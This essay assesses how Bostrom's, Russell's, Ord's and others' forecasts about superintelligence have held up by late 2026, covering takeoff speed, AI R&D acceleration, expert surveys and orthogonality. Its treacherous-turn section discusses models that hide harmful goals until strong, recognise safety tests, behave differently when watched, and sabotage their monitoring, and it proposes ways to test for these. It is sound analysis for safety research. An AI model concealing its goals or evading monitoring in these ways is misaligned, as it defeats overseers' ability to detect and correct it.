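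Eden's second reason has held up less well. By autumn AI was speeding up at least some of science. On 6 October OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, including computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs. The next day the company revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others, after a sign error undermined one argument and work that depended on it. Another OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow; *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a page on LessWrong, mentions this as common knowledge. Many people in 2014 would have been surprised to hear that a machine that understood language could produce such results, though not that it still couldn't do everything.

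If Bostrom's "very short step" meant a short time, then three and a half years without a fully general AI counts against a claim he made with "in all likelihood". Suppose a delay this long had a 10% chance under his view and an 80% chance under a rival view, on which language is one skill among many. The likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125, so someone who started with even odds would end up about 11% confident in Bostrom's view. These numbers are invented, but only very different ones would reverse the conclusion. If the condition in his claim was met only in 2026, there has hardly been any delay, and the ratio is close to 1.

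If he meant a short step in difficulty, the claim holds up better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's models barely improved at predicting text between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of the progress came from later training, which rewards a model for solving problems, and from letting models reason at length before they answer. So OpenAI went from a chatbot to a system that could do hours of research work largely by adding a second stage of training to models that were about as good at predicting text as before. One could fairly call that a short step, although thousands of people worked on it.

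The clearest evidence against the claim concerns the mechanism behind it. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom shifts between three ideas of intelligence: the ability to do most human mental tasks, a single quantity that agents have in different amounts, and skill at prediction and planning. The claim about language fits the second idea best. If one quantity lay behind every ability, an AI with enough of it for adult conversation would have enough for everything else. Current models' abilities are much more uneven. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress sped up on three measures of capability around the time companies introduced reasoning models, but not on a fourth, which allows a model only five attempts at writing working code, with no outside tools. It suggests that companies had not trained their models for those conditions. If each new ability needs its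 own training, getting from language to everything else takes many steps, some of them short.

Eden's verdict therefore seems right about the claim as Bostrom worded it, but too harsh on the idea behind it. Someone who instead thought language was a narrow skill, like chess, would have expected a language program to be no better at mathematics than a chess program, and that mistake looks larger than Bostrom's.

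### Fast takeoff

Bostrom describes the speed of a takeoff with a simple formula, which Thorstad sets out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort each further unit of improvement takes. Once a machine does most of the work of improving itself, optimization power grows with its intelligence, and the pace of improvement depends on how recalcitrance changes. I stands for intelligence, t for time and k for a constant.

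| As the machine improves, recalcitrance | Growth | Result |
|---|---|---|
| rises in proportion to I | dI/dt = k | steady: the same gain every year |
| stays the same | dI/dt = kI | exponential: the same percentage gain every year |
| falls in proportion to I | dI/dt = kI² | hyperbolic: infinite at a finite date |

Nothing really becomes infinite, so growth can follow a hyperbolic curve only up to a point, and the question is how far. In one of Bostrom's examples, which Thorstad cites, the machine's intelligence first doubles in seven and a half months, reaches a thousand times its starting level by month 17.9, and would become infinite at month 18.

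Thorstad doubts that any such growth would last long enough to produce a machine many times more intelligent than people. He opposes what he calls the singularity hypothesis, which holds that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow, that the growth will accelerate, and that it will continue until machines decide humanity's fate. Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence, so his dispute with Bostrom is over the probability of B given A. He says his objections don't show that an explosion is physically impossible.

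He points out first that such an extraordinary claim needs correspondingly strong evidence. Rapid growth often stops. World population grew so quickly for much of the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model projected that it would reach infinity by 2026.

Secondly, good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, so that the easy ones are caught first. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars spent on research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014 only because companies put more labour and money into research, while the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold. Machines may be better researchers than people, but the remaining problems will still be the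 difficult ones.

Bottlenecks are a third obstacle. If nine-tenths of a process became instantaneous and the last tenth took as long as before, the whole would run only ten times faster. Physical constraints are a fourth. New chips need factories and energy, and transistors cannot shrink below the size of atoms. Finally, Thorstad argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady gains on tasks such as chess and weather prediction. If intelligence improves the same way, explosive growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow far more explosively still.

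These objections concern things that people can measure before anyone builds a superintelligence. Bostrom's claim is conditional on a machine that can do AI research as well as people can. A weaker condition, that machines do a substantial part of that research, already holds. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, examines how much this has sped up AI development at one company. The Rundown AI reports the main finding, that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. The study was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible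 interpretations.

A weak version of Bostrom's story predicts a doubling, but a doubling doesn't contradict Thorstad. If half the work of AI research became instantaneous and the other half did not speed up at all, the slow half would be a bottleneck, and the pace of progress would double and then stop rising. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that the result rules out the strongest views about bottlenecks, which hold that a shortage of computing power for experiments would have prevented even this much acceleration. He adds that computing power could still become a bottleneck later, and calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is more alarmed, and stresses that METR observed no bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further.

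A second set of figures, which looks more dramatic, comes from *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which analysed data that OpenAI had published on thirteen of its models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Log-perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen before, in this case OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. It fell by about 0.022 a year between 2022 and early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast, after a break in the trend in February 2026.

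This is weak evidence that an explosion has started. OpenAI used only a small amount of text for the measurement and changed the way its models split text into pieces partway through the series. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, suspects the bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement, although Mowshowitz doubts it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that the figure misses everything a model learns in its second stage of training. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish news report, notes that two broader indexes of what models can do show no such break. METR's researchers hypothesize that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use a long answer to reason.

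Even if the break is real, AI doing AI research may not have caused it. The LessWrong user gw thinks OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, solved the problem early in 2026, and then applied two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of computing power all at once. In a comment added in late 2026 to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist gives a similar explanation of Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's models had begun to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training them to reason, and nobody attributed that to AI doing AI research. Anthropic's models doubled their rate of improvement about a year later, perhaps for the same reason.

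The two rival accounts explain the jump about as well as a feedback loop does, so the jump alone can't show which explanation is correct. The three explanations lead to different predictions for the next year or two. If the company was catching up, its progress should slow once it has used its backlog of ideas and chips. If AI systems are improving AI systems, progress should keep accelerating even when the company adds little computing power.

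*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) defines r as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (how much a company can do with the same chips) divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. If AI systems do all the research, progress explodes when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1. Suppose r is 2. Doubling efficiency then takes only about 1.4 times as much total research, and the doubled efficiency lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips, so each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much total research but only twice as many researchers are available, so it takes twice as long as the last.

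This makes Thorstad's pond measurable, because r is low when the remaining fish are hard to catch. Estimates of r from the past few years are probably too high, because some improvements to algorithms help only when a company also trains bigger models, and during an explosion there would be no time to build many more chips. Davidson guesses that the error is small and asks AI companies to publish the data that would show its size. A careful estimate of r well below 1, with computing power held constant, would be strong evidence against a fast takeoff, and it could come years before anyone built a superintelligence.

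Steady growth in intelligence would also count against a decisive advantage, because that claim relies on accelerating growth. In Bostrom's example, a takeoff reaches a thousandfold gain at 17.9 months. A rival about ten months behind would have just doubled its intelligence, and would face a machine about 500 times more intelligent than its own. If intelligence grew by the same amount every month, a ten-month lead would matter much less. Leads so far have been of this less decisive kind. OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 put it ahead of its competitors for a while, and Anthropic's later acceleration closed the gap. Hanson would have expected that, but so would Bostrom, because his claim is about a lead that opens during a takeoff.

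### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's claim about what he calls the treacherous turn is odd to test because it predicts good behaviour at first. If a machine has goals that conflict with ours and is clever enough to see that people would stop it, it will cooperate while it is weak and act on its goals once it is strong. Good behaviour beforehand is equally likely from a trustworthy machine (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it can't tell us which kind we have.

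A safety test can rule out machines that have bad goals and don't hide them. Suppose fifty of a laboratory's hundred machines are trustworthy, thirty have bad goals and show them, and twenty have bad goals and conceal them. The test catches the thirty. Fifty of the seventy that pass are trustworthy, so passing raises the chance that a machine is trustworthy from 50% to 71%. But it also raises the chance that the machine is concealing bad goals from 20% to 29%, and repeating the test a thousand times will not reduce that chance.

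The test becomes less useful as machines get cleverer. If forty-five of the fifty bad machines could conceal their goals, the test would catch five, and only about 53% of the machines that passed would be trustworthy. A machine can conceal its goals more easily if it can recognise a test. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, a METR research note, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) used AI agents to explore 19 tests of whether models behave well and 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the surroundings looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A trustworthy model may notice these signs too, so noticing them doesn't show that a model is untrustworthy. But we learn less from a recent model's good behaviour in a safety test than from an older model's.

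Bostrom's claim is easier to test than it looks, because laboratories can deliberately create the condition it describes. Researchers could train a model to have a harmful goal, let it learn that they would retrain it if they knew, and see whether it starts to hide the goal. If increasingly capable models kept pursuing such goals openly, that would be evidence against the claim, at least at those levels of ability. If the models hid their goals, a second team that didn't know which models had them could try to find out, and the laboratory would learn how good its tests are.

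Researchers can also compare how a model behaves when it seems to believe it is being watched with how it behaves when it seems to believe it is not. A trustworthy machine has no reason to behave differently, so a consistent difference would favour the treacherous explanation. Bad behaviour is good evidence of untrustworthiness in either setting. For instance, a trustworthy machine would very rarely sabotage its own monitoring, so catching a machine doing it once is more informative than a year of polite answers.

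## Which claims carry dates or probabilities, and how have they fared?

Dated forecasts can be checked once the date passes, unlike conditional claims, whose conditions may never be met. The four books contain few dated forecasts for their length, and the main ones fit in a small table.

| Claim | Author | The "if" | Falls due | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade | Bostrom | They keep improving by about one dan a year | 2022 to 2024 | A program won in 2016 and 2017; the "if" was false |
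| Nobody will emulate a human brain within about fifteen years | Bostrom | None | About 2029 | Holding |
| A century of faster computers won't be enough to rerun evolution | Bostrom | Computers keep improving at the old rate | About 2114 | Doubtful on his own figures |
| The chance of no human-level machine by 2075, or even 2100, is above 10% | Bostrom | Science continues without major disruption | 2075 to 2100 | Open |
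| Superintelligence will take about eighty years | Russell | None stated | About 2100 | Open |
| AI has a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century | Ord | People respond roughly as Ord expects | About 2120 | Open, and no outcome can refute it |

Tegmark has no row because his dates are either part of a story or other people's opinions.

### Go, brains and computing power

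Bostrom's forecast about Go starts from 2012, when the Zen series of programs had reached 6 dan in fast games, the level of a very strong amateur. A decade from then is 2022, and a decade from the book's publication is 2024.

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of eighteen international titles, by four games to one. A stronger version won all sixty of its online games around the end of that year, and Eden probably had these games in mind when dating AlphaGo's mastery to the end of 2016. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, by three games to nil.

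Even if only Ke Jie counts as the world champion, a program beat him five to seven years earlier than Bostrom's sentence suggested, so anyone who had planned around it would have been badly late. The Go program Zen chose its moves by playing out large numbers of possible games. DeepMind combined a similar search with deep neural networks, and that change of method made programs improve faster than the earlier trend.

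Bostrom's clearest forecast is about whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in great detail and running a working copy of it on a computer. He wrote that this route to superintelligence "will not succeed in the near future (within the next fifteen years, say)". The forecast is unconditional, and one working emulation before about 2029 would refute it.

Bostrom's reason was that several difficult technologies had to come first. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary written for an online study group, lists them as scanning the brain, turning the scans into a model, and building a computer that can run the model. According to the summary, he expected all three in very roughly the middle of the century.

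Nobody has emulated a human brain. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many, and emulating a brain takes much more than a wiring diagram.

This was a safe forecast, though. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) called emulation "far outside current capabilities", and the physicist Richard Jones has argued that it is not feasible at all. People who doubted every kind of advanced AI would have made the same forecast as Bostrom, so its success is not evidence for his views over theirs.

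He was less confident that AI itself would stay out of reach for fifteen years. He thought it conceivable, "though unlikely", that somebody would soon find the insight needed to write a seed AI on an ordinary personal computer. A seed AI is a modest program that improves its own design until it becomes very capable. As far as anyone knows, nobody has found that insight. In the opening chapter he made no forecast about another "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest like those the field suffered in the 1970s and late 1980s.

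The claim about rerunning evolution covers a century of computing progress, but a reader can check the arithmetic in a minute. Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of evolving nervous systems within one year would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations a second. The fastest computer at the time reached 3.39 × 10<sup>16</sup>, and ordinary computers took about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* quotes his conclusion that even a century of continued progress at that rate "would not be enough to close this gap".

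A century allows 100 / 6.7 ≈ 14.9 tenfold increases, which would bring the fastest computer to about 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> operations a second. That is just enough time for his lowest estimate, which would take 97 years, but far too little for his highest, which would take 184. The larger uncertainty is in the estimates. One commenter in the reading group pointed out that they cover only the neurons, not the computation needed to test which simulated animals are fittest. Another thought that good engineers might need many orders of magnitude less computation than nature did.

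Bostrom also calculates that if the world economy keeps growing as it has for fifty years, the world will be about 4.8 times richer by 2050 and 34 times richer by 2100. That implies growth of about 3.9% a year, and actual growth has been somewhat slower. But he doesn't seem to expect steady growth. He goes on to consider a transition as large as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, after which the economy would double about every two weeks, though he says he places little weight on such extrapolations.

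### Bostrom's dates from 1998

Bostrom was bolder about dates when he was younger. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) outlined the case for believing in "superhuman artificial intelligence within the first third of the next century", or by about 2033. Bostrom estimated that the human brain performs between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. If computers kept doubling in speed every twelve to eighteen months, the fastest would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher between 2015 and 2024.

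Computers reached both forecast speeds on time. In 2005 Bostrom added a postscript noting that IBM's Blue Gene/L had attained 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, and the supercomputer Summit passed 10<sup>17</sup> in 2018. This confirms the hardware forecast but not the assumption that a computer with that much power could match a brain.

He did worse on software. He made "a wild guess" that in about fifteen years, by 2012, neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough for engineers to copy them, but they did not. He also wrote that backpropagation, a standard method of training artificial neural networks, worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well". Engineers now use it to train networks with hundreds of billions of adjustable connections, including every leading language model. If superintelligence arrives by 2033, it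 will probably come from a method he thought scaled poorly.

In 2008 he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, because one could also outline a case against. His overall probability of superintelligence by 2033 was below 50%. He published that number twenty-five years before the deadline, which makes his view easier to score, though a critic might call it a way of escaping a forecast that looked shaky. If superintelligence arrives by 2033, his forecast will score worse than one of 80%.

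By 2014 Bostrom had stopped giving a date. He told readers of The Conversation that he had no strong opinion on timing, and when an interviewer asked how long we had, he answered "Nobody knows." In that interview, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), he recommended spreading probability across a wide range of dates instead of thinking about one year. This is good advice, but a forecaster who follows it can hardly ever be badly wrong.

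From 1998 to 2014, Bostrom consistently forecast that people would develop superintelligence once they could. In 1998 he said so "pretty confidently", because every step towards it would be profitable. In the 2014 interview he called the question of whether to stop building AI idle, because "there is no prospect of us actually doing so". Near the end of *Superintelligence*, he calls the chances that everyone will have the sense to stop "almost negligible".

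A lasting worldwide halt would be strong evidence against his forecast, and none has happened. But in 1998 he thought strong political opposition was conceivable only once the issue was human-level machines or better, so the hardest test of the forecast may still be ahead.

### The survey of experts

The dates that people most often quote from *Superintelligence* come from a survey and are not Bostrom's own forecasts. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes the survey in full. In late 2012 and early 2013, Müller and Bostrom wrote to about 550 people in four groups, and 170 replied. They asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, which the questionnaire called "high-level" because "human-level" tended to provoke resistance.

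| Group | Replies | 50% chance by (median) | 90% chance by (median) | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of human level (median) | Chance that the impact is bad or extremely bad (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% | 35% |
| Attended 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% | 36% |
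| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% | 19% |
| Among the 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% | 31% |

The estimates in Müller and Bostrom's survey are conditional, but people usually summarise them without the conditions, as even odds of human-level machines by 2040 to 2050, nine in ten by 2075, superintelligence within thirty years after that, and a one-in-three chance that it turns out badly. For the dates, respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. For the speed of the move to superintelligence and its impact, they were told to assume that human-level machines would exist at some point.

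The question about impact asked about the long-run effect of human-level machines and did not mention superintelligence, so a respondent worried only about mass unemployment could have answered "bad". Müller and Bostrom nevertheless link the answers to the arrival of superintelligence when they summarise the survey.

The combined figures also depend on who replied. People from the conferences on artificial general intelligence, who were the keenest on the idea of such AI, supplied 42% of the replies and gave the earliest dates. On average they put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24%, compared with 8% among the most cited authors. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longstanding critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied, but only three then did, too few to show how the majority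 who never replied differed from those who did.

Medians hide some of the disagreement too. The median even-odds date was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because a few respondents chose dates centuries away. When asked for the year by which they would be 90% confident, 28 people, one in six, ticked "never". Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of the averages, which makes the experts look more certain than they were.

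Only the 10% date has passed. The median respondent gave human-level machines a one-in-ten chance of arriving by 2022, and they didn't arrive, which we should expect nine times in ten if such forecasts are well calibrated. The definition requires a machine that can do "most human professions", and Müller and Bostrom admitted afterwards that they should have said whether they meant most kinds of profession or the ones that most working people do. As of December 2026, machines surely don't meet the definition on either reading, because so many jobs, from nursing to plumbing, require physical work. But as AI takes on more office work but little manual work, the ambiguity could eventually decide whether the forecast counts as correct.

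Older forecasts can be checked against more years of results. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, organisers asked 123 people when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Six said within ten years and were wrong. Fifty said it would take more than fifty years, and fifty said never. In 2009, 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence were much more hopeful. They gave even odds of a machine passing the school exams of nine-year-olds by 2030 and the Turing test by 2040. Language models have already done the first and passed versions of the second, earlier than even this group expected.

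There is little evidence that expert opinion is a good guide to dates. Armstrong and colleagues found no difference between the timelines of experts and those of everyone else, and no sign that either group was converging. Müller and Bostrom note that predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" regardless of when people are asked, and the median in their own survey, 2040, was 27 or 28 years away. Bostrom suggests that forecasters favor about twenty years because it is soon enough to get attention, far enough away to allow for breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe, and roughly as long as a forecaster has left before retirement.

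He also disagreed with the survey's results. A 10% chance that human-level machines would not exist by 2075, or even 2100, seemed to him "too low". He thought it more likely than the respondents did that superintelligence would follow soon afterwards, and that the outcome would be either extremely good or extremely bad. Progress since 2014 counts against his view on timing, but that view will be hard to refute. If he gave human-level machines a 75% chance by 2075, against the survey's 90%, their arrival in 2035 would favour the survey by a likelihood ratio of only 0.9 / 0.75 = 1.2.

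### Russell's eighty years

Tegmark also reports a poll of AI researchers at a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. Their median date for human-level AI was 2045, and some guessed that it would take hundreds of years. Tegmark concludes that the experts disagree and nobody knows.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell estimates that superintelligence will arrive in about eighty years, which he notes is more conservative than the typical researcher's estimate. That is roughly the lifetime of a child, the estimate the *Daily Telegraph* printed, and counting from 2019 it comes to about 2100. Russell gives no margin of error, so it isn't clear whether arrival in 2070 would count as correct. If superintelligence arrived in the 2030s, the estimate would be wrong by more than sixty years, but he had already told Fortson that it was probably wrong.

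Russell explains his reluctance to name a date with a story about nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in the newspaper the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

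The story of Szilard's walk shows that a breakthrough can be near even when the leading expert says it is far off. It is no evidence that a breakthrough in AI is near, because people don't tell stories about the times an expert was doubtful and no breakthrough followed. There was also some warning before the first reactor. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago didn't achieve a chain reaction until December 1942, more than nine years after Szilard's walk. By 1940 or so, a forecaster who couldn't have predicted when Szilard would have the idea could still have made a reasonable guess about when a reactor would work.

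### Ord's one in ten

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates a one-in-ten chance that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals don't match human values, will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years, or by about 2120. He offers this as a rough best guess that could easily be three times too high or too low, a range of about 3% to 30%.

Ord's forecast is unconditional, but it depends on his assumptions about several conditions. For example, if there is an even chance that anybody builds an AI capable of such a catastrophe by 2120, his overall estimate of one in ten implies a one in five chance of catastrophe if somebody does. His estimate also allows for the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risk, and would have been higher if he had assumed that nobody would try harder than in 2020.

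Ord's estimate is hard to check because it already allows for the work he expected people to do on AI safety. If governments and companies spend the next thirty years making AI safe and nothing terrible happens, a critic can say that Ord was alarmist, and Ord can say that people did what he hoped they would. They could settle part of the argument if he had written down in 2020 how much effort he expected. He ought then to raise his estimate if people did much less than that, and lower it if they did much more.

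Neither outcome can refute Ord's estimate, just as neither rain nor dry weather can refute a 70% chance of rain. Either outcome is evidence only to the extent that it shifts the odds between his estimate and another, such as one in a hundred.

If the risk is the same every year, a total risk of 10% over a century means a yearly risk of about 1 in 950, and a total of 1% means about 1 in 9,950. The chance of getting through *n* years is then 0.9<sup>n/100</sup> under Ord's estimate and 0.99<sup>n/100</sup> under the lower one.

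| Years without a catastrophe | Probability if the risk is 1 in 10 | Probability if the risk is 1 in 100 | Likelihood ratio in favour of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.4% | 99.9% | 1.006 |
| 25 | 97.4% | 99.7% | 1.02 |
| 50 | 94.9% | 99.5% | 1.05 |
| 100 | 90% | 99% | 1.1 |

Ord's book came out in 2020, and the six safe years since then favour an estimate of one in a hundred over his one in ten by a factor of only about 1.006. Someone who began with even odds between the two should now be 50.1% confident in the lower one, and a whole century of safety would raise that only to 52.4%. Reaching 2120 safely would therefore not prove Ord wrong, although it would be good evidence against an estimate of nine in ten, since a safe century is nine times as probable under Ord's estimate.

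The yearly risk is probably not constant. If almost all the danger comes after somebody builds a superintelligence, the years before that are equally safe under both estimates, so surviving them favours neither. If the whole risk had instead fallen between 2020 and 2026, surviving those years would favour the lower estimate by a factor of 1.1.

A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, since it is ten times as probable under Ord's estimate. Nobody could use that evidence if the catastrophe killed everyone, but Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe also includes outcomes that leave survivors, such as a permanent loss of control over the future.

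Survival may not count as evidence, because people can only ever observe that they have survived, whatever the risk was. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns against similarly inferring from our own existence that evolution was likely to produce intelligent life, since nobody would be here to notice if it hadn't. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* notes that philosophers disagree about such inferences. For the six years since 2020 the dispute hardly matters, because the ratio is 1.006 if survival counts as evidence and exactly 1 if it doesn't.

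The puzzle about survivors matters more for natural risks such as asteroids, where Ord does rely on humanity's long record, than for advanced AI, which has no such record. Our species has existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural risks had a 1% chance of wiping us out in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be 0.99<sup>2000</sup>, about two in a billion. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, it would be about 82%. Our record is therefore long enough to rule out a high natural risk, unless the puzzle about survivors undermines the inference.

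### How Kurzweil's predictions scored

If a forecast can't be scored, one can still look at the forecaster's record on others. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has a long record. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains specific predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and Armstrong and colleagues had the 2009 predictions scored.

Nine volunteers judged these predictions, which were divided into 172 statements. Each worked through the statements in a random order and judged at least ten, and one judged all 172. Kurzweil had plainly chosen 2009 because it was ten years away, so the volunteers also counted predictions as correct if they had come true by 2011.

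| Verdict | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Impossible to classify | 58 | 11% |

The volunteers judged statements true or weakly true in about 42% of their assessments. A separate group on a volunteering website was harsher, marking 57% as false or weakly false, but that exercise was neither blind nor randomised. In his own reviews, Kurzweil scored himself 102 out of 108 (94%) and 127 out of 147 (86%).

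Whether 42% is good depends on how surprising the predictions were, which is hard to judge in hindsight. "Computers will be faster in 2009" would have been certain to come true and therefore worthless as a prediction. Many of Kurzweil's predictions were much more specific. One was that people would combine idle computers across the internet into virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. Armstrong and colleagues considered 42% impressive for predictions of this kind.

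They were less impressed by Kurzweil's grading of his own predictions. He judged nine in ten correct, while independent judges put the figure at four in ten, and a forecaster who overrates himself that much is not learning much from his mistakes. They concluded that his model, in which computing power keeps growing exponentially, deserves more attention than his personal judgement. Experts are often better at building predictive models than at making predictions.

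Nobody can yet score Bostrom, Tegmark, Russell or Ord this way. Of the six claims in the table at the start, only the one about Go has passed its date, and its condition was false. Kurzweil has far more known errors than any of them because he made far more claims that could be wrong.

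## How do claims of possibility become a claim of serious risk?

Ord assigns a probability to the danger from AI, but the orthogonality thesis implies only that a superintelligence with harmful goals is possible. Something can be possible and still have almost no chance of happening. A fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row, but the chance is less than one in 10<sup>30</sup>.

Harm is likely only if four more things are likely. People have to build such systems, the systems' goals have to turn out harmful, the systems have to seek power to a dangerous degree (Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit), and people have to fail to stop them. The orthogonality thesis bears only on the goals, and it removes just one reason for optimism about them, the idea that intelligence would guarantee good goals. Dung, who defends the thesis, says that the risk is significant if superintelligence is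 likely to arrive and giving it harmless goals is very difficult, and calls both "strong assumptions".

### One word, two meanings

Vincent Müller, who ran the survey of experts with Bostrom, thinks the argument goes wrong before anyone gets to probabilities. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct it like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
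2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They accept both premises but argue that the conclusion doesn't follow, because "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise, they say, intelligence is general, so a superintelligence outdoes people at practically everything, presumably including thinking about which goals are worth having. In the second, intelligence is instrumental, meaning only skill at achieving whatever goal the agent already has.

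They then try using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If it means general intelligence, the second premise looks doubtful, because people reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, and a superintelligence should be able to do the same. If it means instrumental intelligence, the first looks doubtful. Programs that play Go better than any human already exist, and they are no threat because they have no information about anything beyond the board.

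A Go program would become dangerous only if it could step outside the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if somebody switches it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They see no reason why a machine that can think like the general could work out that killing everyone would help it win at Go, but couldn't work out that some things matter more than winning.

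Häggström replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. There are four ways a superintelligence might keep a bad goal: it can't reflect on its goals, it can but doesn't, it reflects but doesn't change them, or it changes them but doesn't act on the new ones. Häggström rejects the first because a superintelligence can by definition do any kind of thinking that we can, and the last because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve, which leaves the second and third. A machine that did reflect would judge a new goal by the one it already had, and a machine whose goal was to win at Go would rarely win more games by giving up that goal.

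Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to accept it. A clever agent can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it won't believe this, because it is clever. It can likewise consider whether killing everyone has "negative utility". If utility means the number of games won, it will correctly answer no.

A commenter on *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* (Cannon, 2021), a LessWrong post about the paper, offers a way to imagine this. You are in a simulation full of unconscious characters, and all the real people will be tortured forever unless white wins a certain game of Go. You would bribe the character playing black and make sure nobody switched you off. If someone objected that stabbing a character was wrong, you would understand the objection and ignore it. The example is imperfect because, unlike a Go machine, you would have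 a moral reason for wanting white to win.

Häggström's reply closes the gap that Müller and Cannon found. "Intelligence" can mean skill at finding means to an end in every area of life. This is broad enough to cover noticing an off switch, but it doesn't include caring whether the end is good. The exception is Häggström's Moral Realism Tall Order, under which an intelligent enough machine would discover what is right and have to act on it.

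The same commenter pointed out that most people who worry about AI believe only that a superintelligence *could* be out of control, not that it definitely would be. One of the paper's authors replied that perhaps the argument didn't need the stronger claim. But with "could" in the first premise, the repaired argument shows only that a catastrophe could happen.

Häggström also reads the conclusion as a claim of nonzero probability, since "a risk is a nonzero probability that something will go wrong". Häggström puts the risk over the next hundred years at roughly Ord's 10%, but for reasons set out in a separate book. That number can't be derived from the two premises.

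### Carlsmith's six premises

The clearest attempt to fill in the missing steps is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The paper considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately what they could do by gaining power over people. Such a system need not be a superintelligence, because it might be worse than us at many other things.

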